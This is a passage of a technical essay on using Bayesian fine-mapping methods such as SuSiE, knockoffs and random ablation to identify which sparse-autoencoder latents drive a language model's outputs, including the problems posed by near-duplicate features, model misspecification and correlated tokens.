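Suppose x₁ and x₂ are identical on every training input, and the network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The output depends only on w₁ + w₂, so a small change to either weight has the same effect on the training loss. Gradient descent therefore changes both weights by the same amount at every step, and the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its initial value. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.1 and the task requires a sum of 1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This also shrinks the difference, so both weights drift towards 0.5.

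Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (*Neural Mechanics*, 2020) proved a general version of this result. If certain weights can change together without affecting the loss, a corresponding combination of weights stays constant during training with very small steps. For symmetries like the one above, weight decay makes that combination shrink exponentially. Their predictions closely matched the training of an image classifier, but the symmetries they tested there did not involve duplicate inputs.

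The same reasoning applies approximately to latents. Suppose two latents with directions d₁ and d₂ always have the same activation z, and a later layer responds to a direction u. Its responses to one unit of each latent are u·d₁ and u·d₂. Each training step adds a multiple of z(d₁ + d₂) to u, which changes both responses equally if d₁ and d₂ have the same length. In practice the two responses only tend to change equally, because other active latents also affect u and the directions d₁ and d₂ move during training. This still suggests that the earlier example with two equal activations, where the later layers respond only to the second, is unusual for a trained network.

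Nearly identical features behave similarly because training separates them slowly. Suppose a linear network learns y = x₁ from two inputs with a correlation of 0.99. Both weights start at zero, and the loss is half the squared error. The network learns the sum of the weights 199 times faster than their difference. When the sum reaches 0.99, the weights are about 0.51 and 0.48, even though y does not depend on x₂. Much longer training would move all the weight to x₁, but with a weight decay rate of 0.01, the weights settle at about 0.75 and 0.25.

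The table compares SuSiE's answers with the truth for two exact copies whose weights are 0.7 and 0.3, given plenty of data.

| Question | SuSiE's answer | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Does at least one copy have an effect? | Yes | Yes |
| What is the probability that copy 1 has an effect? | 0.5 | 1 |
| What is the probability that both do? | 0 | 1 |
| What is the expected coefficient of copy 1? | 0.5 | 0.7 |
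| What is the combined coefficient of both copies? | 1 | 1 |

The credible set {1, 2} is still correct, because it means only that at least one member has an effect. The combined coefficient is also correct. But a researcher who takes the inclusion probabilities literally would expect ablating copy 1 to remove all of the effect or none of it, when it removes 70%. Allowing more single effects does not help, because the first one already accounts for everything the two copies contribute.

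In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) measured how correlated inputs affect what networks learn. They generated artificial maps of sea surface temperature with 460 grid cells and defined the outcome as a sum of nonlinear functions, one for each cell, so they knew every cell's true contribution. For each combination of nine levels of correlation between cells and four training set sizes, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 360 in total. They then estimated each cell's contribution with standard attribution methods.

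Stronger correlation made the agreement between the estimates and the true contributions much more variable, but did not lower it on average. Attributions from networks trained on the same data also differed more from one another. Tests of whether the attributions described their own network gave similar scores at all levels of correlation. Krell and colleagues therefore concluded that the networks had learned different functions that predicted the outcome about equally well. With a million training examples, the extra variation largely disappeared. Attributing the output to blocks of neighbouring cells instead of single cells also made the results more consistent.

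These results are a problem for someone who uses a network to learn about the ocean, because another equally accurate network might point to other cells. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) adds that features selected by attribution can preserve a model's accuracy without reflecting the right mechanism, especially when the discarded features are correlated with the retained ones. The results are less of a problem for someone who wants to explain one particular language model, since only that model's function matters and the attributions remained about as faithful as before.

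### False certainty without noise

In genetics, noise stands for everything that affects a trait apart from the variants in the regression. A language model has almost no random noise, because the same prompt gives the same log-probabilities every time, apart from rounding. The residual of a regression therefore consists of whatever the regression fails to represent. This would be an advantage if the linear model were correct and complete, because the true cause would fit perfectly and even a proxy correlated with it at 0.999 would not. When the linear model is wrong, SuSiE treats the misfit as random noise that more data will average out.

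A small example shows how badly this can go. Suppose a network computes y = x₁³, where x₁ has a standard normal distribution. The correlation between x₁ and y is

3/√15 ≈ 0.775

A second variable, x₂, has a correlation of 0.99 with x₁ and 0.78 with y, but the network does not use it. Such a proxy can arise if x₂ is mostly x₁, plus some random variation and a very small amount of the curve in y that a linear fit on x₁ misses. Because of that small amount, x₂ has a slightly better linear fit to y than x₁, the actual cause.

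If SuSiE estimates the noise variance from the data, the log Bayes factor in favour of the proxy is approximately

(n/2) × log[(1 − 0.775²)/(1 − 0.78²)] ≈ 0.0106n

With 100 prompts, the expected natural log odds in favour of the variable that the network ignores are 1.1, and both variables stay in the 95% credible set. At about 280 prompts, the log odds are large enough to exclude x₁, the variable that the network uses. At 10,000 prompts they are about 106, or odds of 10⁴⁶ to one. The standard deviation across samples of that size is only about 22, so nearly every sample would favour the wrong variable.

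The credible set is then {x₂}, which excludes the true cause, x₁. Its purity is perfect because it has only one member. Allowing ten effects does not recover x₁, because once SuSiE has subtracted the contribution of x₂, the correlation between x₁ and the residual is only 0.004. Collecting more prompts increases the false certainty, and prompts are easier to obtain than human volunteers. Checking the gradient does reveal the error, because the gradient of the output with respect to x₂ is zero. A method that can fit a curve to each variable would also reveal it, because it would find that x₁ explains y perfectly.

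Statisticians call a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied Bayesian comparisons between misspecified models because analyses of evolutionary trees often gave contradictory answers with probabilities near 100%. Their simplest example compares two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both are equally wrong, so a sensible method would stay undecided. But each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis by 1.5, and the gap between heads and tails typically grows with the number of tosses. After 1,000 tosses, the method gives one of the hypotheses a probability above 99% in 73% of experiments, and after a million tosses it does so in more than 99% of them.

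The posterior eventually favours the less wrong hypothesis, but this can take a lot of data. When Yang and Zhu compared 42% with 60%, the worse hypothesis, 60%, still received a probability above 0.99 in 14.8% of experiments with 1,000 tosses. In the cubic example, more data will not correct the result, because the proxy is the better linear predictor and the posterior converges on it.

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found the same instability in published research. In one comparison of nine economic models, one had received a probability of 0.99. They resampled the data 1,000 times and repeated the comparison each time. Some model exceeded 0.99 in 35% of the samples, but five different models won at least once.

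They also derived a formula for how much the log Bayes factor between two linear regressions varies from one dataset to the next. It varies more when the models make very different predictions, when they have many parameters that they do not share, and when they underestimate the true noise. Regressions on nearly identical features make almost the same predictions, so comparisons between them should be relatively stable. The formula multiplies every source of variation by the variance of the true noise. A network has no such noise, so the formula gives zero for a fixed set of prompts. Repeating the analysis on the same prompts would therefore give the same answer, even if it is wrong.

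Using different prompts can expose some errors of this kind. In *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, Huggins and Miller (2020) ran a simulation modelled on fine-mapping, with ten strongly correlated variables. Only variable 5 affected the outcome, through its cube, but the analysis assumed linear effects. When they allowed one effect, the posterior correctly concentrated on variable 5. When they allowed two, in large samples it concentrated on either {2, 3} or {7, 8}, each about equally often, and neither pair contains variable 5. The more flexible analysis gave a worse answer because linear effects of two wrong variables can approximate the cubic effect better than linear effects of a pair that includes variable 5.

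Their remedy is to draw about 100 datasets from the original with replacement, compute the posterior for each, and average the results. Making each dataset smaller than the original gives more cautious answers. When the model is seriously misspecified, they suggest a size of about n^0.75, or roughly 3,300 observations from an original 50,000. In the simulation, this made the probabilities much more stable and moved some of the probability back to variables 4, 5 and 6. The method works less well when the model is correct, because it understates the evidence. In the cubic example, averaging would weaken the preference for x₂ but not reverse it, since most resampled datasets would also favour x₂.

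Another option is to give the data less weight. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) tested one such method, SafeBayes, in an experiment designed to be difficult. Standard Bayesian regression did very well when the model was correct but very badly when it was wrong. SafeBayes did much better when the model was wrong and only slightly worse when it was correct. But reducing the weight of the data only shrinks the log Bayes factor. To keep x₁ in the 95% set of the cubic example, the weight would have to fall below 3%, and x₂ would still come first.

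### Effects that change and variables that switch

The regression assumes that a latent has the same effect on every prompt. If a latent raises the output by 2 units on half of the prompts and has no effect on the rest, its coefficient will be near 1, which is wrong for every prompt. A credible set can still identify the latent correctly, because its average effect is not zero. The set is evidence that the latent matters for some prompts, but the coefficient does not predict the effect of ablating it on a particular prompt.

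The variables themselves can also change when someone intervenes. Many SAEs use a rule called TopK, which scores every latent, keeps the k highest positive scores as activations, and sets the rest to zero. A slight rise in the score of a latent just below the cutoff can therefore make its activation jump from zero to a substantial value. If the cutoff is 1 and an edit raises a latent's score from 0.98 to 1.02, its activation rises from 0 to 1.02.

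Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, ablated single latents in small Pythia language models and measured the effect on the next layer's SAE. In the main comparison, each SAE has 32,768 latents and keeps 16 active at a time. Across five public pairs of SAEs, ablating one latent changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, latents that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change in activations. Reducing a latent's activation by only a tenth changed which latents were active in 19% to 25% of cases.

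Attribution graphs, a common way to map how latents affect one another, don't account for this switching. They use gradients to predict how the scores will change, but keep the original selection of active latents. Li proposed a "margin graph", which predicts the scores in the same way and then reapplies the TopK rule. The table compares the two for one pair of SAEs in Pythia-70M. The first error is relative to the true change in the next layer's activations. The second is the average error, in logits, in predicting the model's preference for the correct verb form by writing the predicted activations back into the model.

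| Prediction | Median error in latent activations | Average error in the output |
|---|---|---|
| No change at all | 1 | 0.237 |
| Keep the original selection | 0.739 | 0.146 |
| Select the latents again | 0.121 | 0.285 |

Selecting again predicts the latents far better but the output worse, even worse than assuming that the ablation does nothing. When latents switch on and off, their decoder directions add up to a change typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the network itself. The reconstruction error, which is the part of the network's state that the SAE fails to reconstruct, changes in the opposite direction and cancels the excess. Li's test kept the old reconstruction error, so the excess remained and made the output prediction worse. This result comes from one task and one pair of SAEs.

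Much of the switching therefore comes from the SAE's selection rule rather than from the network. Results from an SAE without a fixed number of active latents support this. Ablation still made some latents cross zero in 69% of cases, but those latents accounted for only about 5% of the change, and keeping the original selection gave a median error of 0.075. Using the network's output as the regression outcome avoids the worst of the problem, while a regression that predicts another latent's activation has to handle these jumps.

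Switching also affects the columns of a regression before anyone intervenes. Two latents can have almost the same score on a prompt, yet one is recorded as active and the other as zero because only one place remained. Near copies can then look less alike than they are. Li found a related effect when comparing SAEs trained with different random seeds. Combinations of one SAE's latents reproduced 85% of another's attribution graph, measured by squared size, but only 47% when Li used just the active latents. Adding back the tenth of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of that drop. Recording scores as well as activations would preserve this information.

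The gain from selecting again also shrinks when an edit affects many latents. When Li ablated all 16 active latents at once in the same Pythia-70M pair, the margin graph had a higher median error (0.670) than the standard graph (0.631). Rerunning the model gives the exact answer. On a GPU, it was also 3.5 times faster than building the margin graph for the 48 edits Li timed at each position.

### Many small effects

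SuSiE also assumes that few variables have an effect. As in genetics, many small effects can combine to make an inert variable look important. Suppose 1,000 uncorrelated latents, each with variance 1, have effects of 0.05 or −0.05 on the output. Another latent has no effect but correlates with each of them at 0.03 or −0.03, with random signs. The contributions partly cancel, but their sum typically has a size of

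√1000 × 0.05 × 0.03 ≈ 0.047

The output has a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the inert latent typically has a z-score of about 3 with 10,000 observations and 9.5 with 100,000. Looking at the individual correlations would not reveal a problem.

How often networks spread effects this widely is uncertain. The clearest hint comes from the experiment by Krell and colleagues, where stronger correlations spread the attributions over more grid cells even with large training sets. The outcome depended on all 460 cells by design, so the experiment does not show how many latents matter for a typical behaviour of a language model. But a network that splits weight between copies of a feature would produce the same pattern, and would turn a sparse cause in the training data into several smaller effects in the network.

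If the small effects are spread fairly evenly, SuSiE-inf's background term can absorb them, but the method then misses some real signals. An analyst can also check the sparsity assumption directly by multiplying each latent's gradient by its activation, which gives a first-order estimate of the effect of ablating that latent. A sparse model is reasonable if the ten largest estimates account for most of the total. If thousands of latents contribute similar amounts, a short list of credible sets leaves out most of the effect, even when every set contains a latent with a real effect.

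### Tokens from the same document

A language model produces activations for every token, or word fragment, so a few hundred documents can supply 100,000 rows of data. Rows from the same document are not independent. A document about contract law activates legal latents throughout, and anything unusual about its style affects the residual for all its tokens. Treating every token as an independent observation therefore overstates the evidence.

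The standard correction divides the number of observations by a quantity called the design effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the formula for the resulting effective sample size:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the average number of observations in a cluster, such as a document, and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. Even a small ρ matters when clusters are large. With 25 observations per cluster and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal sample size.

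*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses from only 350 prompts, which it repeated across models and settings. The correlation within prompts was 0.171, so the effective sample size was about 1,716, and the original confidence intervals were too narrow by a factor of about 2.3. The direction of the main effects did not change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) grouped its data by prompt because, for one measurement, counting every row as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

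For a regression coefficient, ρ is approximately the within-document correlation of the latent's activation multiplied by that of the residual, so the correction differs between latents. Suppose the data consist of 200 documents of 500 tokens each, and the residuals of two tokens in the same document correlate at 0.1. The activations of a latent for the document's topic might correlate at 0.5 between the two tokens, and those of a latent for commas at 0.01.

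| Latent | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Inflation of z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of the document | 0.05 | 26 | 3,850 | 5.1 times |
| Commas | 0.001 | 1.5 | 66,700 | 1.2 times |

An uncorrected analysis is therefore biased towards latents that stay active throughout a document. If 10,000 such latents had no effect, the largest z-score among them would typically be about 20, compared with about 4 if the observations were independent.

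The correction also makes near copies harder to tell apart. In the earlier table for a cause and a proxy correlated at 0.99, a z-score of 20 gave the cause a probability of 0.98. If the design effect is 26, the corrected z-score is 3.9 and the probability falls to about 0.54. The researcher needs more documents, because longer ones would hardly help. With 200 documents and ρ = 0.05, the effective sample size cannot exceed 4,000, however many tokens each document contains.

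Dividing every z-score by the square root of its design effect is a rough approximation, because it does not describe how the observations are related. Using one row per document is simpler and safer, but it discards information about latents that vary within documents. Modelling the clusters is more complete. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared ways of calculating confidence intervals for benchmarks that ask several questions about the same passage. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage across sample sizes. SuSiE-inf already allows for correlated noise between people with similar genotypes, and a term for noise shared within documents would have the same mathematical form.

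Dependence also comes from sources other than documents. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) points out that attention heads in the same layer receive the same inputs, so testing each head as if it were independent exaggerates the evidence. Latents in one layer also share their inputs, so ten similar latents that all correlate with the output are not ten separate confirmations. Repeated prompts are the extreme case, because a network without random noise returns the same output each time. ρ is then 1, and running a prompt 100 times provides no more information than running it once.

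If an analyst uses Huggins and Miller's averaging method on tokens, each new dataset should consist of whole documents drawn at random, because tokens from the same document are dependent. If the analyst draws individual tokens instead, nearly every document is represented in every resample, and the results look more stable than they are. Huggins and Miller mention resampling in blocks for dependent data, but their proofs cover only independent observations.

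## Selecting sets of features in practice

As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply SuSiE to a language model's internal features. The closest attempts apply other selection methods to SAE latents or fit sparse regressions to ablation results. The main difficulty is nearly identical features for methods that rely on recorded activations, and interactions between features for methods that use ablations.

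### Testing latents against artificial copies

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to look for latents related to sentiment. For each latent, the analyst generates an artificial variable, called a knockoff, without using the outcome. The knockoff has the same correlations with the other latents as the original does, so a latent with its own information about the outcome should predict it better than its knockoff does.

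Enkhbayar fitted a lasso-type logistic regression to all the latents and knockoffs together. Each latent's score W is the absolute size of its coefficient minus that of its knockoff. If a latent has no information of its own, W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. The method selects every latent with W of at least t, where t is the smallest value that satisfies

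(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and q is the target false discovery rate.

Enkhbayar ran 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, through Pythia-70M and kept the 512 most active of 32,768 latents in one layer. At q = 0.1, the method selected 129 of these, with t = 0.158. By the formula, at most 11 latents can have scored −0.158 or lower.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% do not. The claim about the 75% does not follow, because a latent that carries information can still miss the threshold for lack of data. The scores suggest that more than 25% carry information. Of the 512 latents, 332 had positive scores and at most 180 had negative ones. Latents without information should produce equal numbers of each, so roughly 150 or more probably carry some.

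Near copies cause trouble because of how Enkhbayar generates the knockoffs. The method subtracts a single number s from the covariance between each latent and its own knockoff, so a larger s makes them easier to tell apart. To keep the construction mathematically possible, s can be at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of the latents' covariance matrix. If all latents have variance 1 and two of them correlate at r, that eigenvalue is at most 1 − r. The correlation between a latent and its knockoff is then at least

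1 − 2(1 − r) = 2r − 1

At r = 0.99, this is 0.98. It would be 1 for exact copies, but Enkhbayar adds 0.002 to each variance for numerical stability, which lowers the value to about 0.996.

Since s is the same for every latent, one near-identical pair makes all 512 latents hard to distinguish from their knockoffs. For example, a latent might have a real effect, no close neighbours and an expected z-score of 5. If its knockoff correlates with it at 0.98, the knockoff has a 31% chance of having the larger z-score, by the earlier formula for a cause and its proxy. The error limit can still hold, but the method loses most of its power. Enkhbayar does not report the smallest eigenvalue, so it is unclear how much this affected the 129 selections.

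Knockoffs test whether a latent adds information beyond all the others. When two latents are exact copies, neither does, so the correct result is to select neither, and better knockoffs would not change that. Methods such as Spector and Janson's BLiP avoid this problem because they can report the copies as a group.

The guarantee also requires knowing the joint distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar approximates it with a normal distribution, although SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. The latent with the third-highest score was active on only 5.2% of sentences, but a knockoff drawn from a normal distribution is almost never zero. The 10% limit is therefore approximate at best.

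The outcome in this study was the text's label, not Pythia-70M's output, so a latent that registers sentiment but does not influence the model's predictions would pass the test. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the selected latents need not be causally important.

### Redundant latents and groups made by hand

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) addresses redundancy more directly. It modifies the Shapley value, a common importance measure, which is how much a feature improves a model's prediction when features are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order. MinShap takes the minimum instead of the average.

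In their example, X₁ determines X₂, X₂ determines X₃ and X₃ determines the outcome, with noise added at each step. Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ add no information about the outcome. Their Shapley values are still positive, at 0.33 and 0.83, compared with 1.83 for X₃. The minimum improvements are 0, 0 and 1, so MinShap keeps only X₃.

MinShap works if a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set, a condition Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity. The condition fails when an outcome requires two features together. Each adds nothing until the other is present, so MinShap would discard both.

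Exact copies satisfy the condition, but MinShap still discards both when it works from recordings, because neither copy adds anything once the other is included. In the toy example, it would select none of the four variables. In Zheng and Raskutti's simulations, MinShap was accurate and gave stable selections at correlations of up to 0.9, but the simulations did not include near-identical variables.

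Zheng and Raskutti also outline a version for neural networks, which restores latents one at a time while the rest are off. Two copies with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would then both count as important, because each always adds its share to the output. They expect null monotonicity to hold approximately for SAEs because latents combine roughly additively. But later layers can still combine latents nonlinearly, and they have not tested this version on a neural network.

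Researchers who draw attribution graphs often group latents by hand, merging those that seem to represent the same thing, such as several latents for Texas, into a single node. This makes a graph with hundreds of latents readable. But a hand-made group doesn't mean the same thing as a credible set, and two exact copies with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 illustrate the difference.

| Type of set | What it claims | Result for the two copies, from recordings |
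|---|---|---|
| Credible set | At least one member has an effect | {1, 2} |
| Hand-made group | The members have related meanings and play a similar role | {1, 2}, as one node |
| Knockoff selection | On average, at most a share q of the selected latents add nothing beyond the others | Neither copy, apart from errors |
| MinShap selection | Every member adds something beyond the others | Neither copy |

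If copy 2 had no effect, the credible set {1, 2} would still be correct, but the hand-made group would wrongly suggest that both latents contribute. Ablating the whole group would not reveal the mistake, because the total effect would be the same either way. The researcher would also have to ablate each latent separately to find it.

A hand-made group can also usefully combine features that fall in separate credible sets. In the earlier case of a concept split among nine latents, a researcher who recognises the concept can treat the latents as one unit instead of nine credible sets. However, this grouping depends on the researcher's judgement and has no stated probability.

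### Switching features off at random

A researcher who can run the model doesn't have to accept the correlations in recorded activations. Ablations can produce a dataset without them:

1. For each run, decide separately and at random whether to leave each feature on or ablate it.
2. Run the network and record the output.
3. After many runs, fit SuSiE to the outputs, with a column for each feature that is 1 when the feature was on and 0 when it was off.

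The columns now describe the switches instead of the activations, so even two latents with identical activations have different columns. With 1,000 runs, 1,000 features and even odds of ablation, the largest correlation between any two columns would be about 0.15 by chance. At a z-score of 5, the same formula gives odds of about 200,000 to 1 against a feature whose column correlates at 0.15, whereas a proxy correlated at 0.99 had nearly even odds. Credible sets should therefore shrink quickly to single features.

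Random switching also removes the kind of false signal that the cubic example produced. If a feature has no effect on the output, the average output is the same whether the feature is on or off, however nonlinear the network is, so its true slope is zero. If two exact copies contribute 0.7 and 0.3 to the output, those are their true slopes, whereas SuSiE applied to recordings gives each an expected coefficient of 0.5.

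Several studies have used this design without SuSiE. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry mostly studied image classifiers in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024). In one classifier with 22,720 filters, they ablated a random 5% of the filters in each of 100,000 runs and fitted an ordinary linear regression for each image. The regressions' predictions for new combinations of ablations had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true results, compared with only 0.34 for predictions that added up the effects of single ablations.

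If only a few features matter, a lasso can replace ordinary regression and needs fewer runs. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes different combinations of sentences from a prompt to find which ones a language model's answer relied on. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough because two sentences accounted for most of the answer.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions in the text. With only 100 runs, a lasso picked five of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing those five lowered accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 41 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on general tests by only 1 point.

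The choice of heads was less reliable than this result suggests. With 100 runs, the lasso found on average only a third of the five heads that ranked highest when each head was ablated separately. With 300 runs, it found about half. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads account for most of the damage, so the other three in the top five matter little. Even so, the top two matched only half the time with 100 runs. The lasso does not show which of its five choices are well supported.

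*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) ablated about 5% of 1,152 heads in each of 200 runs, so each head was ablated in only about ten runs. It describes its lasso as a way to rank the heads and does not assume that they act independently.

There are far more latents than heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared activations on pairs of prompts and found that between 10,700 and 31,100 latents per example had different activations and so received an attribution score. Ordinary regression would need at least as many runs as latents. A sparse method could need far fewer, but only if a few latents account for most of the total effect and their individual effects roughly add up.

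### Two features that can each do the job

Suppose the output is 1 if feature 1 or feature 2 is on, and 0 if both are off. In the intact network both are on, so ablating either one alone leaves the output at 1. A researcher who tests features one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

Now suppose each feature is on in a random half of the runs. The output is always 1 when feature 1 is on and averages 0.5 when it is off, because the output then depends on feature 2. The slope for feature 1 is therefore 0.5, and by symmetry so is the slope for feature 2. With 100 runs and nothing else affecting the output, each feature would have an expected z-score of about 7, and SuSiE would normally return {1} and {2}.

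Those sets are correct, because both features can affect the output. The slopes also correctly predict that removing both features lowers the output by 1. But they imply that removing one lowers it by 0.5, when the true change is zero.

A slope in this design is an average over the possible states of the other features, so it depends on how many of them are on. The table compares this case with one where the output is 1 only if both features are on.

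| Chance that each feature is on | Slope if either feature is enough | Slope if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The other feature is always on | 0 | 1 |

At 50% ablation, the slopes are the same whether either feature is enough or both are needed. Ablating only 5% of features keeps the network closer to its normal state, but it makes features that can replace each other hard to detect. It also takes about five times as many runs to estimate a slope equally precisely, if the noise is the same. Using two ablation rates would distinguish the two mechanisms, as would adding a column for the product x₁x₂, whose coefficient is −1 if either feature is enough and 1 if both are needed.

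Adding every such product is impractical, since 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) therefore designs the on-off patterns so that an algorithm can find the few strong interactions without testing every combination. One of its examples is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". The positive tone comes from the combination of "never" and "fails", but methods that score words separately give each word credit for it. SPEX handles up to about 1,000 inputs and predicted the effects of removing words or sentences up to 20% better than those methods.

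SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number roughly tenfold by fitting decision trees to the results. It relies on the observation that strong interactions usually come with strong effects for smaller subsets of the same features. This holds in the "either is enough" example, where both features have slopes of their own, but not in the earlier example where the outcome occurs when exactly one of two features is active, because neither has a slope of its own at even odds.

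Butler and colleagues also applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, three layers at a time. Interactions, particularly between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers. When they removed many heads at once, choosing the heads using the interactions preserved more accuracy than choosing them with a lasso.

Bair and colleagues treat interactions as noise and consider them unnecessary for finding the most important heads. With 300 runs, their lasso did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500. But they gave ProxySPEX only a tenth of its original number of runs and limited its search to 96 heads, so the comparison does not show whether interactions matter.

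Near copies are likely to interact in this way. Butler and colleagues note that redundancy in training data typically occurs between highly correlated examples, such as near-identical images. If the same is true of latents, random switching removes the correlation between the columns, but the redundancy can still appear as an interaction. When the copies' contributions simply add up, there is no interaction and the regression handles them well.

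### When later layers compensate

Real networks often behave a little like the "either is enough" example. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads and measured the change in the score of the correct next token. They compared this change with each head's direct effect, the amount the head itself adds to that score. In one of their illustrations, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2 because later parts of the network make up the other 0.3.

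This self-repair occurred in models of several sizes and families, mostly for heads in later layers. It was incomplete on average but varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes more than made up for the removed head. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, which rescales the network's state. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) asks whether an output should be attributed to the component that affects it in the intact network or to the components that compensate when that one is removed. The answer depends on whether the aim is to explain normal behaviour or to suppress it. Suppressing it may require ablating all of these components.

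Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating parts are already active before a failure, rather than backups that switch on after it. They studied how four language models judge statements as true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each model carried more than half of the total effect. They weakened this signal in steps and then reversed it, instead of deleting it outright.

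Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later components, of which 68 responded reliably and approximately linearly. Of these, 52 were "counterweights", which oppose the main signal. Their opposition weakens when the signal does, which looks like repair. Straight lines fitted to the responses also predicted the results at strengths not used in the fitting, though only within the range of normal activations.

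A counterweight creates an interaction even though its response is linear. Suppose Rushing and Nanda's head adds 0.5 to the score and a single counterweight accounts for all of the compensation by subtracting 0.3 whenever the head is on. The score is then

| Head | Counterweight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0.2 |
| On | Off | 0.5 |
| Off | On | 0 |
| Off | Off | 0 |

Ablating only the head gives an effect of 0.2, which is the effect of removing it from the deployed model. The head's own contribution, its direct effect, is 0.5. Random ablation at even odds gives a slope of 0.35, the average of the two. The slope doesn't measure either effect exactly, but it is a good reason to shortlist the head for further tests.

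### Where credible sets still help

Credible sets are most useful when investigators cannot run the model. They might have only stored activations and outputs from a system that its developer has withdrawn or will not share. They cannot compute gradients or perform ablations, but a credible set shows which latents investigators cannot distinguish using these records. It does not prove that ablating a latent in the set would have changed the output.

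Fine-mapping methods could also help when each ablation run takes a lot of compute, for example because it involves a whole benchmark. With 100 runs and 1,024 heads, each ablated with probability one half, the ablation patterns of some pairs of heads would correlate at nearly 0.5 by chance. A lasso always returns some list of heads. SuSiE would return a small set for a head with strong evidence and a large set, or none, for a head with weak evidence, which would help the researcher decide which heads to test in the next runs.

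A researcher could save more runs by switching similar latents together. If 20,000 latents are grouped into 1,000 blocks of 20, the latents in each block have the same column, so SuSiE can only select or reject the block as a whole. The next round would switch latents individually within the selected blocks. This approach can miss a block whose latents have opposite effects that cancel.

Researchers can also use recordings to shortlist latents for ablation. For a credible set of eight latents, they can test all 256 on-off combinations and so measure every interaction within the set. However, the shortlist may leave out the latent that matters, so researchers with access to the network's weights should add the latents with the largest gradient attributions. In tests by Guo and colleagues, these had far larger effects than latents chosen by probes.

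### A test with planted duplicates

An experiment could test whether SuSiE's probabilities can be trusted for latents. Shah and colleagues ran a related check on their own method. They trained an image classifier on data in which half of the aeroplane pictures contained a blue square. Adding the square to other pictures then cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. Their regression identified 25 filters whose removal restored accuracy on pictures with the square to 84%. The method therefore found filters that matter, but nobody knew beforehand which filters carried the effect, so the test could not measure how often its selections were wrong.

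Planting duplicates of a latent would provide that knowledge. The researcher would pick a latent that clearly changes the output when ablated, and then add copies of four kinds:

- **An inert noisy copy.** This is an extra column of data that equals the latent's activation plus random noise, with a correlation of 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999. It is not connected to the network, so it has no effect.
- **An inert misleading copy.** The difference from the original is a small part of whatever a linear fit on the original fails to explain. This recreates the cubic example.
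- **A shared effect.** Two latents with the same activation replace the original, with 0.7 and 0.3 times its decoder direction. The network behaves exactly as before, but ablating one copy removes a known share of the effect.
- **A replaceable pair.** The code adds the original contribution to the network's state if at least one of two switches is on. This creates a true "either is enough" case.

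The researcher would repeat this for a few hundred latents and run SuSiE on the recordings, using separate documents to avoid overstating the evidence. For the inert copies, the researcher would first measure how often a credible set contains the copy but not the original. According to the earlier calculations, this should happen less than 1% of the time, or in about two cases in 200, when there is one noisy proxy and the regression model is correct. Ten cases in 200 would be strong evidence that the probabilities are wrong.

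The probabilities should also be accurate. Among columns that receive between 70% and 80% of a pair's total probability, about three quarters should be originals. If the share is close to three quarters for noisy copies but far lower for misleading ones, the problem is the linear model, not the fitting algorithm. Repeating the test with more documents would show whether the errors shrink or, as in the cubic example, grow.

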